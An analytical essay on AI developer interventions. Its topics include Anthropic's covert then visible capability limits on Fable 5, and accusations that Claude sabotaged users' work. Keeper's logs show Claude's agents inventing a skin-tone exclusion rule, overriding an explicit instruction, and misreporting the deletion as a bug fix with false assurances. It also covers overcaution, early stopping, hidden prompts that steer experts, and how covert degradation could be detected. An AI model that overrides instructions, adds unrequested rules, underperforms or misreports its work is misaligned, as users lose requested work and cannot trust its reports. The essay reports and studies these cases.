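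For example, an engineer might ask for code that spreads a training run over 1,000 chips and receive a program that works but leaves a fifth of them idle. She would probably blame her network or her own settings. This example is invented because Anthropic didn't give a sample of a degraded answer or say how much worse the answers would be.

### What Anthropic announced

The announcement appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the original wording. Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were building pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares text and feeds it to a new model), building the systems that spread training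 over many computers, and designing chips for machine learning. Fable would answer these requests itself rather than pass them to another model, but Anthropic would make its answers worse through "methods such as" prompt modification, steering vectors or PEFT, and users would see no sign of this. The phrase "such as" meant that Anthropic could also use other methods.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could still be large. About 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer if they sent 0.1% of all requests, or about 3% if they were heavy users and sent 1%.

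Most customers were more likely to read the launch post than the card. The post, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In it, Anthropic promised to inform users whenever one of these classifiers sent a request to Claude Opus 4.8. The post did not mention the safeguard on frontier development, so someone who read only the post would have expected a notice whenever Anthropic restricted an answer.

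### The stated motive

Anthropic based the restriction on a concern from its February 2026 Risk Report that it could help other developers build AI systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. It was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the companies it worried about most were also the most willing to break them.

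The restriction also protected Anthropic's business, and in a later section heading of the card the company calls these "competitive use safeguards". In the same card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not brought about a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. A smaller speed-up could still help a careless rival, so this judgment does not rule out a safety motive. But Anthropic withheld from others a research tool that it considered safe enough to use itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, as objecting that the leading lab would keep advancing the frontier while sabotaging anyone else who tried, so the imbalance of power would grow.

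### The objections

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them, and he asked why the company had not built a similar visible filter for AI research. He also worried about the precedent, since a company that quietly weakens code could later have its model quietly interfere with a workplace whose use of AI it considered unsafe. He stressed that Anthropic had not done this.

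Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the silent degradation "shockingly hostile" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Willison found the talk of self-improving AI rather like science fiction. He objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

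Some critics described a wider ban than Anthropic had announced. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led the company's work on an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would deliberately perform worse for people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples all concerned building large language models, so the ban probably didn't cover these people, but they couldn't check. An academic measuring Fable's skill at machine learning couldn't check either, and might have published a score that was too low.

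Users could not see when the silent safeguard acted, so they could not report its mistakes as they could with the visible filters. On June 10, for example, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and saw a visible filter switch him to the weaker model. He could report an obvious false alarm, and by the time he published his article, the question got a normal answer.

### The reversal and the rewritten card

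On June 10 Anthropic told Wired and Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. That evening it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's fuller explanation that it hid the safeguards because people can probe visible ones, and invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. In its API documentation, it now lists a "frontier_llm" refusal category and says that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it.

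The restriction on the subject itself remained. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert added a note to his article on June 11 praising the quick change, but said it did not fully restore trust.

Anthropic also rewrote the card on June 11 but left the date of June 9 on its cover. It removed the list of methods, the estimated share of traffic, and a footnote about the alignment of models running under the first version of the safeguard. Anthropic noted in the changelog that it had replaced the safeguard, but not that users could not see the original one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), the original card was still on the company's site in late November, without a changelog. Anthropic therefore had two cards online with the same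 date but different policies, and the more detailed one described a safeguard no longer in use.

### The model's own objections

Section 7.6 of the rewritten card covers model welfare. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, along with what it calls apparent distress. It compares this to "answer thrashing", in which an earlier model kept reversing its answers. The word "deployed" implies that Anthropic tried the prototypes on copies already in use, though the company does not say who was using them. Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and probes on the model's activations, and found no more distress with the launched version of the safeguard than with no safeguard.

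Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised concerns. Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch, but does not explain what they were. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement, though it expressed some concerns about that too.

These interviews are weak evidence about what the model experiences, if it experiences anything. Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check its statements against evidence from its internal states. The reasoning failures are firmer evidence, and they matter to users as well. They show that trying to make answers slightly less useful can damage the model's reasoning in unplanned ways. Anthropic caught this in its prototypes, but customers would have struggled to identify a similar fault after launch because they did not know when the safeguard was active.

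### Errors in press accounts

The model card disclosed the restriction from the first day and stated that Fable would not fall back to a different model. Engadget wrongly reported that Anthropic had left the restriction out of the model's documentation and that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The first error is understandable, because few people read a 319-page card and the launch post did not mention the safeguard. Critics can fairly accuse Anthropic of burying the policy, but not of keeping it secret.

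Suspected distillation requests had fallen back visibly since launch, although WinBuzzer (2026) wrote that they would "now fall back visibly". A company could trigger the distillation filter by collecting millions of Claude's answers about cooking to train its own chatbot. The silent safeguard was separate and covered help with building a model. An engineer could trigger it with one question about chip design.

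### How many requests it would take to notice

To catch the safeguard from outside, a tester would first have to receive an affected answer and then recognise it. If each request has a probability p of triggering the safeguard, the chance that at least one of n requests does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.0003, a 95% chance requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 10,000 requests.

At 20 typical requests a day, that would take about 500 days. In the roughly two days the safeguard lasted, the same user had about a 1.2% chance of getting even one affected answer. If the safeguard affected 3% of a specialist's requests, she would need only 99 requests.

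Recognising an affected answer is harder, because good models also fail at difficult tasks. Suppose Fable normally succeeds at 80% of tasks of some kind, but only 70% when degraded. A failure is then 1.5 times as likely with the safeguard (30%) as without it (20%). For a typical request, one failure would raise the probability of interference only from 0.03% to about 0.045%.

The tester therefore has to compare success rates over many trials, some with the safeguard and some without. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which gives

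n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

trials in each condition, or 580 in all. With 290 trials, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so a true gap of 10 points is 2.8 standard errors wide. Smaller drops need many more trials:

| Success rate when degraded (80% normally) | Trials needed in each condition |
|---|---|
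| 50% | About 36 |
| 60% | About 80 |
| 70% | About 290 |
| 75% | About 1,090 |

The last row also applies if the true drop is 10 points but the classifier recognises only half of the test tasks, because the average drop is then 5 points.

These figures apply only if the tester knows which subject to test. In a random sample of ordinary requests, a 10-point drop in 0.03% of them lowers the overall success rate by only 0.003 points, and detecting that would take about 2.8 billion trials in each condition. Anthropic named the subject in its card, which made the test small enough for a university laboratory to run.

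At Fable's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 580 trials using 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens each would cost only $1,160. Finding a comparison without the safeguard would be harder. Mythos 5 shares Fable's weights, but only vetted partners could use it. A tester could compare pretraining tasks with other programming tasks, but Fable might do worse on the pretraining tasks just because they are harder. After Anthropic switched to visible fallback, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, so the public could no longer collect degraded answers from Fable.

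### The accusations of November 2026

In late November, developers began posting on X that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Their complaints combined two claims. One was that Anthropic had again chosen to weaken some answers, and the other was that Claude was doing things that neither Anthropic nor the customer had asked for. Either problem could produce the same bad code, but the two call for different evidence and remedies.

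A pixel artist who posts as Astropulse compared two image models, one built with Claude and one with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The first still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the second produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored his instructions and built something different from what it described. Edwin Arbus, whom Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) describes as Anthropic's head of product and community communication, replied that the comparison was not side by side because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. If so, Neon had an existing attempt to correct, which makes its better result weak evidence that Claude had held back.

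Several accusers relied on audits by another AI model, with instructions that encouraged it to find fault. One developer, Wappy, asked Neon to find where Claude had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and Neon classed 142 of 413 code changes as "security theater". Youssof Al Toukhi, who makes mobile games, said Claude had written 58 unwanted policies into his product, but his own audit attributed only about 40 to AI agents. Another user pressed Claude about someone else's project until it described what had happened as sabotage, though it added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. None reported auditing similar code by people or other models in the same way, which would have shown how much "sabotage" such audits find in code Claude didn't write.

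### Keeper's logs

The dating company Keeper produced the most detailed evidence. Its chief executive, Jake Kozloski, said he had told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's code. He then published a timeline that an engineer had compiled from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and code history, and Neon had summarised. Freedom Bunker reports Kozloski's account of the sequence.

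On October 15 the engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members listed, including skin tone. On October 20 Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later one of Claude's helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and excluded it by default. Half an hour after that, another helper added skin tone to the exclusions.

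On October 22, Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, its review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported the change as a bug fix. On November 19, Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that the system included every preference. Within 15 minutes, it recorded that about 14% of sampled members had no usable preferences about looks. The next day, a different agent applied the rule to a new task.

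Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Nearly a quarter of them lost other traits too, because the code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone. For instance, a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes.

Crémieux, one of the people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disputed his claim that Claude had made the change silently. On October 22 Claude had also told the engineer that "the fix drops those preferences", and the summary sent with the code for review mentioned it. Kozloski answered that nobody had requested the rule, and that only a bot had reviewed every line at a company producing about a million lines of code a week. Both are partly right, because Claude did give notice where Keeper's people were unlikely to see it, but it had also assured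 the engineer of the opposite and drafted a false assurance for the lead.

If the timeline is accurate, Claude's agents overrode a clear instruction and misreported the result. That is serious misconduct by the model, but poor evidence that Anthropic intervened. A dating app has nothing to do with frontier AI development. The rule also removed preferences for features that Keeper's system does not track, such as freckles, which looks more like clumsy programming than a policy. Training that made Claude careful about race may have encouraged the rule, but the logs aren't enough to establish that. Kozloski also claimed that Claude had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ, but he had released no logs for that claim when Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reported the dispute.

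### Anthropic's reply

Arbus wrote on X that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during long tasks, and said users could ask Claude to review and remove those rules. He confirmed in the same post that Anthropic had run hidden safeguards for the first two days after Fable 5's launch. Overcaution fits much of Keeper's timeline, where one agent invented a restriction and later agents treated it as settled, but it doesn't explain the message that every preference was in.

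Anthropic's own tests support the view that its models sometimes leave work undone. According to the Russian-language *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions on open research tasks. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the agent's instructions and the software that runs it can reduce these early stops.

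Anthropic still restricts AI research through training. In November, it said of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it had held back some abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems, but that this should not interfere with ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. Arbus's denial therefore depends on the difference between limiting what a model can do and training it to spoil work it could do well. That distinction is reasonable, and Anthropic has disclosed the limit publicly. But a limit in the weights can't trigger a notice, so a researcher whose project goes badly can't tell whether she has reached the limit or Claude has stopped early. The limit can't explain Keeper's case, because the code change lists Opus 5.5 as co-author, and Arbus said that model lacks the latest training changes.

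Even a truthful denial about training would not rule out sabotage by the model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code in test scenarios and classifies this as an alignment failure. Keeper's published logs record what the agents did but do not establish whether Claude meant to defeat the instruction or mishandled a rule it believed was binding.

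The June episode made Anthropic's denial harder to believe. On November 28 Kevin Bass posted the original Fable 5 card as proof that the company admits to sabotaging its users' AI work. The card was genuine but more than five months out of date, and it contained no warning that Anthropic had since changed the policy. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development, asked Anthropic for outside audits or benchmarks because it had "done this in the past". Arbus had asked users to send session IDs, which would help Anthropic investigate individual complaints but give outsiders nothing to check.

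## Whether interventions encode social and moral judgments

The dating service Keeper wanted its software to match people by their stated preferences about skin tone, but Claude's agents removed those preferences. An engineer can test whether the code does what Keeper asked, but not whether a dating service should match people this way. Developer interventions often raise the same kind of question, because making one answer more likely than another means deciding what matters, and people disagree about that.

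In their paper on what users want from system prompts, Neumann and colleagues argue that these prompts turn their makers' value judgments into what look like objective constraints. "You are a helpful assistant" sounds like a plain job description, for example, but it leaves open whom the model should help and what counts as help. The argument extends to other interventions, and it has three premises:

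1. An intervention makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so it ranks them.
2. Facts alone often cannot settle which answer should rank higher.
3. Anyone who chooses a ranking that the facts do not settle relies on a view of what is good, fair or important.

If these premises are true, many interventions involve a value judgment. Few people would deny that interventions rank answers, since developers make them to change what the model writes. But the ranking can be unintentional. OpenAI's training rewarded answers that mentioned goblins, though nobody at the company had decided those answers were better. In a case like that, the developer makes a judgment only once it notices the effect and decides whether to keep it.

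The claim about facts is more open to dispute. If a developer retrains a model that multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, the ranking of answers is a matter of arithmetic. Preferring correct answers is itself a value, but this is unimportant because nobody holds the opposite one. It is more useful to ask how much reasonable people disagree about a ranking, and what those who would have chosen differently lose by it.

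### From formatting to faces

Rules about style cause the least disagreement. Hardly anyone would oppose the extracted instruction, quoted by in.gr, to aim for comprehensible and accessible answers. But an answer simple enough for a newcomer may omit qualifications that a specialist needs, so the developer has chosen to put the newcomer's needs first. The specialist loses little, because she can ask for more detail.

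A ban on quoting lyrics is a greater burden on some users. Anthropic tells Claude not to reproduce even one verse, while another instruction in the same collection only requires a chatbot to avoid long verbatim extracts because of copyright. Copyright law does not require the stricter rule, since American law permits some quotation as fair use and many European countries allow it for criticism and review. A critic can print two lines of a song in her article, but Claude won't supply them. Anthropic has put the interests of rights holders and its own legal safety ahead of hers. This is a judgment about acceptable risk, though a modest one, since she can find the lines elsewhere in seconds.

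Almost everyone agrees on the central cases of suicide and self-harm, such as that a model should not encourage a distressed teenager to die, but people disagree about less obvious ones. Anthropic tells Claude Fable 5.1 never to say that self-harm works or helps, even if the user says so first. A woman who has found that it relieves her distress may feel that the model is denying her experience, while Anthropic presumably fears that agreement would reinforce the habit. Research could estimate how each reply affects later self-harm, but could not settle how much extra risk is worth accepting for the sake of candour. Or suppose a terminally ill man in the Netherlands, where doctors may legally help some patients to die, asks how the procedure works. If the model had to answer every mention of wanting to die with a crisis line, it would treat his decision as a symptom of a mental health crisis.

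Even-handedness on abortion still involves moral judgments. When a user asks whether abortion should be legal, the model sets out the best arguments on each side. This is a sensible policy for a product that people with opposite convictions use, but it treats the question as open. People who believe that abortion kills a person consider it closed, as do people who believe that a ban violates women's basic rights. The developer must also decide which questions deserve a balanced answer, since hardly anyone would want one about slavery. Within the abortion debate, a balanced answer about whether abortion causes breast cancer would mislead, because large studies have found no sign that it does. The model must also choose what to call the fetus, and many opponents of abortion would prefer "unborn child".

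An image generator has to choose how people look, which a text generator can often avoid. A request for "a software engineer" doesn't specify a sex or an ethnicity, but the person in the picture must have some appearance. Suppose that 90% of the engineers in the training pictures are men, that 80% of engineers in the user's country are men, and that about half of the country's population is male. A developer could aim for any of these shares, and statistics can't determine which one to match. A share of 80% would accurately reflect the present, while 50% might do more to show girls that the job is open to them. Because the user sees one picture at a time, they would struggle to tell which target the developer chose.

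### Google's Gemini image generator

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. About three weeks later, users on X began posting historically inaccurate pictures it had made. When they requested a German soldier from 1943, Gemini's images included a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. Requests for popes, Vikings and the founders of the United States produced similar errors. Some users also found that Gemini would draw a Black couple but refused to draw a white one.

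On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. The company had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Google restored pictures of people in August, at first for paying subscribers.

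Raghavan's word "tuned" did not specify which intervention Google used. Users posted what they said were Gemini's hidden instructions to add different genders and ethnicities to any request that did not specify them, and not to reveal this. That would be prompt modification, the same method as in the earlier example about locks. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the original model card proposal and a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, told the Washington Post that Google might be adding such words to users' requests. She also suggested that it might be generating more pictures than it displayed and moving those of darker-skinned people to the front, which would give users the same kind of result.

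OpenAI had changed its DALL-E 2 image generator in a similar way in 2022. Users discovered this by asking for a person holding a sign without specifying what the sign said. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", apparently because the hidden words had been added to the end of the request.

The argument's premise about facts explains what went wrong at Google. Showing a range of ethnicities is defensible for an imaginary dog walker because no facts settle the person's ethnicity, but facts do settle much about how a typical German soldier looked in 1943. Google applied a rule meant for open questions to questions with known answers, and it could correct this without giving up its aim of showing varied people. The refusals were a different fault. A request for a white couple and one for a Black couple differ only in race, and historical accuracy gives no reason to treat them differently.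 These refusals were better evidence than the soldiers for critics who saw a political preference in Gemini, though the White House cited the false historical pictures when it later adopted a policy against ideological steering.

### Leaving the model alone

If Google had added nothing, its image model's output would still have reflected people's choices about which pictures to take, publish and caption. In the example of the engineers, 90% of those shown would be men, a share that matches neither the profession nor the population. A developer that knows this and leaves the output unchanged has accepted the ranking in its data.

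It doesn't follow that all rankings are equally good, or that a developer is equally to blame for all of them. A company may not know about a pattern its model picked up from the training data, whereas someone who writes an instruction usually has a purpose in mind. Instructions can also serve their author's interests, which inherited patterns rarely do. The reply is sound against anyone who assumes that a model with fewer rules must be neutral, but it is a poor defence for a company that has secretly favoured its own products.

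### Technical and legal rules

Developers might also reply that many of their rules are merely technical. The threshold of a classifier is a good test, because it is only a number. Suppose the classifier estimates a probability p that a request is harmful. Let F be the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and answering has an expected cost of pM. Blocking is therefore better when

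p > F / (F + M).

If answering a harmful request is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a model should refuse requests with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. A request with a 5% chance of being harmful would be answered in the first case and refused in the second. Engineers can estimate that chance more accurately, but how many harmless requests they may block to stop one harmful one is a moral judgment.

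The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. A technical rule can be uncontroversial if everyone would weigh the errors in roughly the same way, but it still includes that judgment.

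A developer can more plausibly call a rule merely legal when the law leaves it no choice. If a court orders a developer to stop its model from repeating a libel, the legislature and the court have made the value judgment. Most published rules, including the ban on lyrics, go beyond anything a court has ordered. A developer also has to decide whether to apply one country's law to users everywhere. And a company can give a legal reason for a rule that serves its own convenience, as when Meta defended its WhatsApp instructions, including the ban on mentioning regulators, as a way to avoid giving legal advice.

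### Grok and the "politically incorrect" line

xAI's Grok has an account on X that replies to posts in public. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, complained that it was repeating what he called legacy media. Around July 6 xAI changed the account's prompt. It told Grok to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated.

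On July 8, Grok began posting its antisemitic "MechaHitler" messages. In a thread about an account that seemed to celebrate children's deaths in the Texas floods, it pointed to the account holder's Jewish-sounding surname and named Hitler as the man to deal with such people. xAI deleted posts and removed the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt.

On July 12 xAI apologised and blamed other text, which old code had added to the prompt for about 16 hours. The text included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, along with instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said it had found by experiment that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo extremist posts. It did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how much each line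 contributed, or whether the "politically incorrect" line contributed at all.

The words "politically incorrect" in that line only push the model towards claims with a certain reputation, because an instruction to report well-substantiated claims would already cover unpopular ones. Whether such claims need a push is a political question, although the requirement that claims be well substantiated makes the line look like a rule about evidence. The line about offending people goes further because it treats one group's offence as less important.

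xAI's later edits adjusted the same balance. The line it added on July 12 also told Grok not to be afraid to make "fair and rational criticisms", according to the excerpts that Neumann and colleagues reproduce. On July 15 the company deleted a passage that gave Grok a dry sense of humour and permitted vulgarity. Nobody could look up the correct amount of offence for a chatbot to give. xAI had to choose it, and kept changing its mind.

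The instruction about tone is among the mildest rules, those on formatting and style. It would do no harm in a thread about football, but if xAI's explanation is right, it amounted to telling the model to join in when a thread was full of hatred for Jews. A developer therefore can't judge a rule's moral importance from its wording alone.

### Group descriptions in the system prompt

Companies can also introduce a slant when they are only trying to personalise a product. A chatbot with memory may put facts about the user in the system prompt, where she can't see how the model uses them. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such facts change a model's answers more when they appear in the system prompt than when the user supplies them herself.

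The study used six models from 2024 and 50 groups of people, defined by ethnicity, politics, religion, trade union membership, health, or sex and sexuality. In one version, the system prompt stated that the user belonged to one of these groups. In the other, the user's message began with "I am", followed by the group. For each of these 50 audiences, each model wrote a 200-word description of every group, giving 2,500 descriptions per model in each version. A separate program scored how negative each description was.

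For each described group, the team calculated the spread between its highest and lowest scores across all audiences. If centrists scored highest with a socialist audience, at 0.70, and lowest with another audience, at 0.05, the spread would be 0.65. The team then averaged the spreads over the 50 groups. The table shows how much larger the average was when the identity appeared in the system prompt.

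| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |

The effect appeared in five of the six models and was larger in each company's bigger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When it identified the user as a socialist, the response criticized centrists for preserving inequality. When users identified themselves as nationalist or socialist in their messages instead, the model described centrists to both as drawing on ideas from the left and the right.

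The paper's title attributes this to position, but the wording differed too. Only the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which could reasonably be read as a request to adopt the user's outlook. To isolate the effect of position, the team would have had to put the same sentence in both places. The experiment is better evidence that a bland instruction about personalisation can introduce a political slant, wherever it is placed.

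In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as who should receive an organ transplant or a grant. The team compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which without ties is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. When the user was described as Black in the system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant cases A, C, B, D. When the user said he was Black, it ranked them A, B, C, D. Only B and C changed order, out of six pairs, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The answer to the system prompt version also switched into a caricature of Black American speech.

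The user was not one of the patients, so his race was no reason to rank them differently. On five of the six models, all but Claude 3.5 Haiku, placing explicit identities in the system prompt shifted the rankings further from those given without any identity than placing them in the user's message did. Neumann and colleagues do not say which ranking was right. These models are more than two years old, and the effects may differ in size on current ones.

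### Experts and an agent with a hidden lean

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by recruiting 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. The specialists worked with Claude Code for about an hour on invented data from a farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advisory program made farms more productive, then recommend that the cooperative expand or end it.

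*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four decisions that participants faced, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the AI agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt told the agent to argue for it. The agent had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants did not know about any of this.

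| Decision | Options | Participants who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop per hectare, or crop per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels, or changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

Some of these choices look technical but involve fairness. Suppose one large farm grows 90% of the crop and one small farm grows the rest. The program raises productivity by 2% on the large farm and 10% on the small one. Weighted by production, the average gain is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8%. If each farm counts equally, it is 6%. The cooperative's threshold for a worthwhile gain was 3% to 4%, so the first average supports ending the program and the second supports expanding it. Choosing between them depends on whether a small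 farmer's gain should count as much as a large farmer's, which mathematics can't determine.

Across the four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the participants' own opinions can't explain the difference.

Much of this may be guidance for people who had no view yet. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one. But Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that participants who had already chosen a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in only 6% when it agreed.

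The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. The main analysis put the effect at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that a simpler analysis gave 0.037 and that both analyses tested for an effect in only one direction, which makes a low p-value easier to reach. But the four earlier choices may have influenced the recommendation indirectly. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations just from which options the agent had favoured in those choices, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

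When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Someone reading their reports would have had no reason to ask about the agent's instructions.

TecnoAndroid objects that accepting a sound argument is not the same as giving up one's judgment. That is fair, since both options were defensible and following the agent was not a mistake. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and in 39% of decisions the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Other research suggests that people also follow an AI system when it is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard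 questions with deliberately false AI suggestions. They admitted ignorance less often than people without AI, their accuracy fell to about a third, and their confidence nearly doubled.

The Anthropic study has several limits. It used one task, and the hidden prompt made the agent more partisan than it would normally be. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 were less experienced, so this is weak evidence that the agent helped, but it suggests that refusing an agent's advice also carries risks.

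Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when the work matters to them or the AI's leaning conflicts with their own. She is probably right that few people would let a coding agent settle their view of abortion. But the task was less neutral than she suggests, because weighting farms involves a value judgment. People may be easier to steer on value judgments they mistake for technical details, since they don't think to resist.

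Agents can favor certain options even when nobody assigns them a preference. In a check that KIberblick describes, agents without a hidden lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This is the study's best evidence for the reply that leaving a model alone is also a choice. When analysts decide independently, some will weight farms equally and others by production, and readers can compare their results. But if most analysts use the same model, its default could decide the question for nearly all of them. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' concern that preferences nobody chose could influence policy and the direction of research.

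AI agents can also bias a whole analysis, even when there is no person to persuade. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents personas with opposing prior beliefs and had them analyse the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents reached different and often opposite conclusions. Human researchers do this too, but an agent can try many plausible analyses quickly and cheaply, which makes selective analysis easier to produce and harder to detect.

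### Measuring even-handedness

Developers that accept that their interventions encode social and moral judgments may still hope to show by measurement that their models are fair. Claude Fable 5's system card, for example, includes a test that pairs requests from opposing positions. A pair might ask for one essay in favour of legal abortion and one against it.

This test treats a model as neutral if its two answers are symmetrical, with comparable depth and quality. It can catch a model that writes a polished essay for one side and a perfunctory one for the other, without anyone having to decide who is right about abortion. But someone still has to choose the topics, and pairing two requests implies that both deserve equal effort. Equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism, for example, would be a fault. The comparison also depends on how the grader, another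 Claude model, rates quality.

A model could treat both sides the same by being equally unhelpful to them, so Anthropic measures refusals separately. It also reports how often the model mentions opposing views. A higher figure is better only if users benefit from hearing the other side. An undecided voter probably does, but a student assigned one side of a debate may just want an essay arguing for it.

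Other definitions of neutrality would favour different answers. Suppose that 60% of adults in a country support legal abortion. One model gives each side half of its answer, and another divides the space 60 to 40 to reflect public opinion. A third leaves out the moral question and reports only what researchers know about the effects of different laws. Each model's developers could call it neutral, but each model would fail a neutrality test designed for one of the others. The second model would also have to give different answers in countries where public opinion differs.

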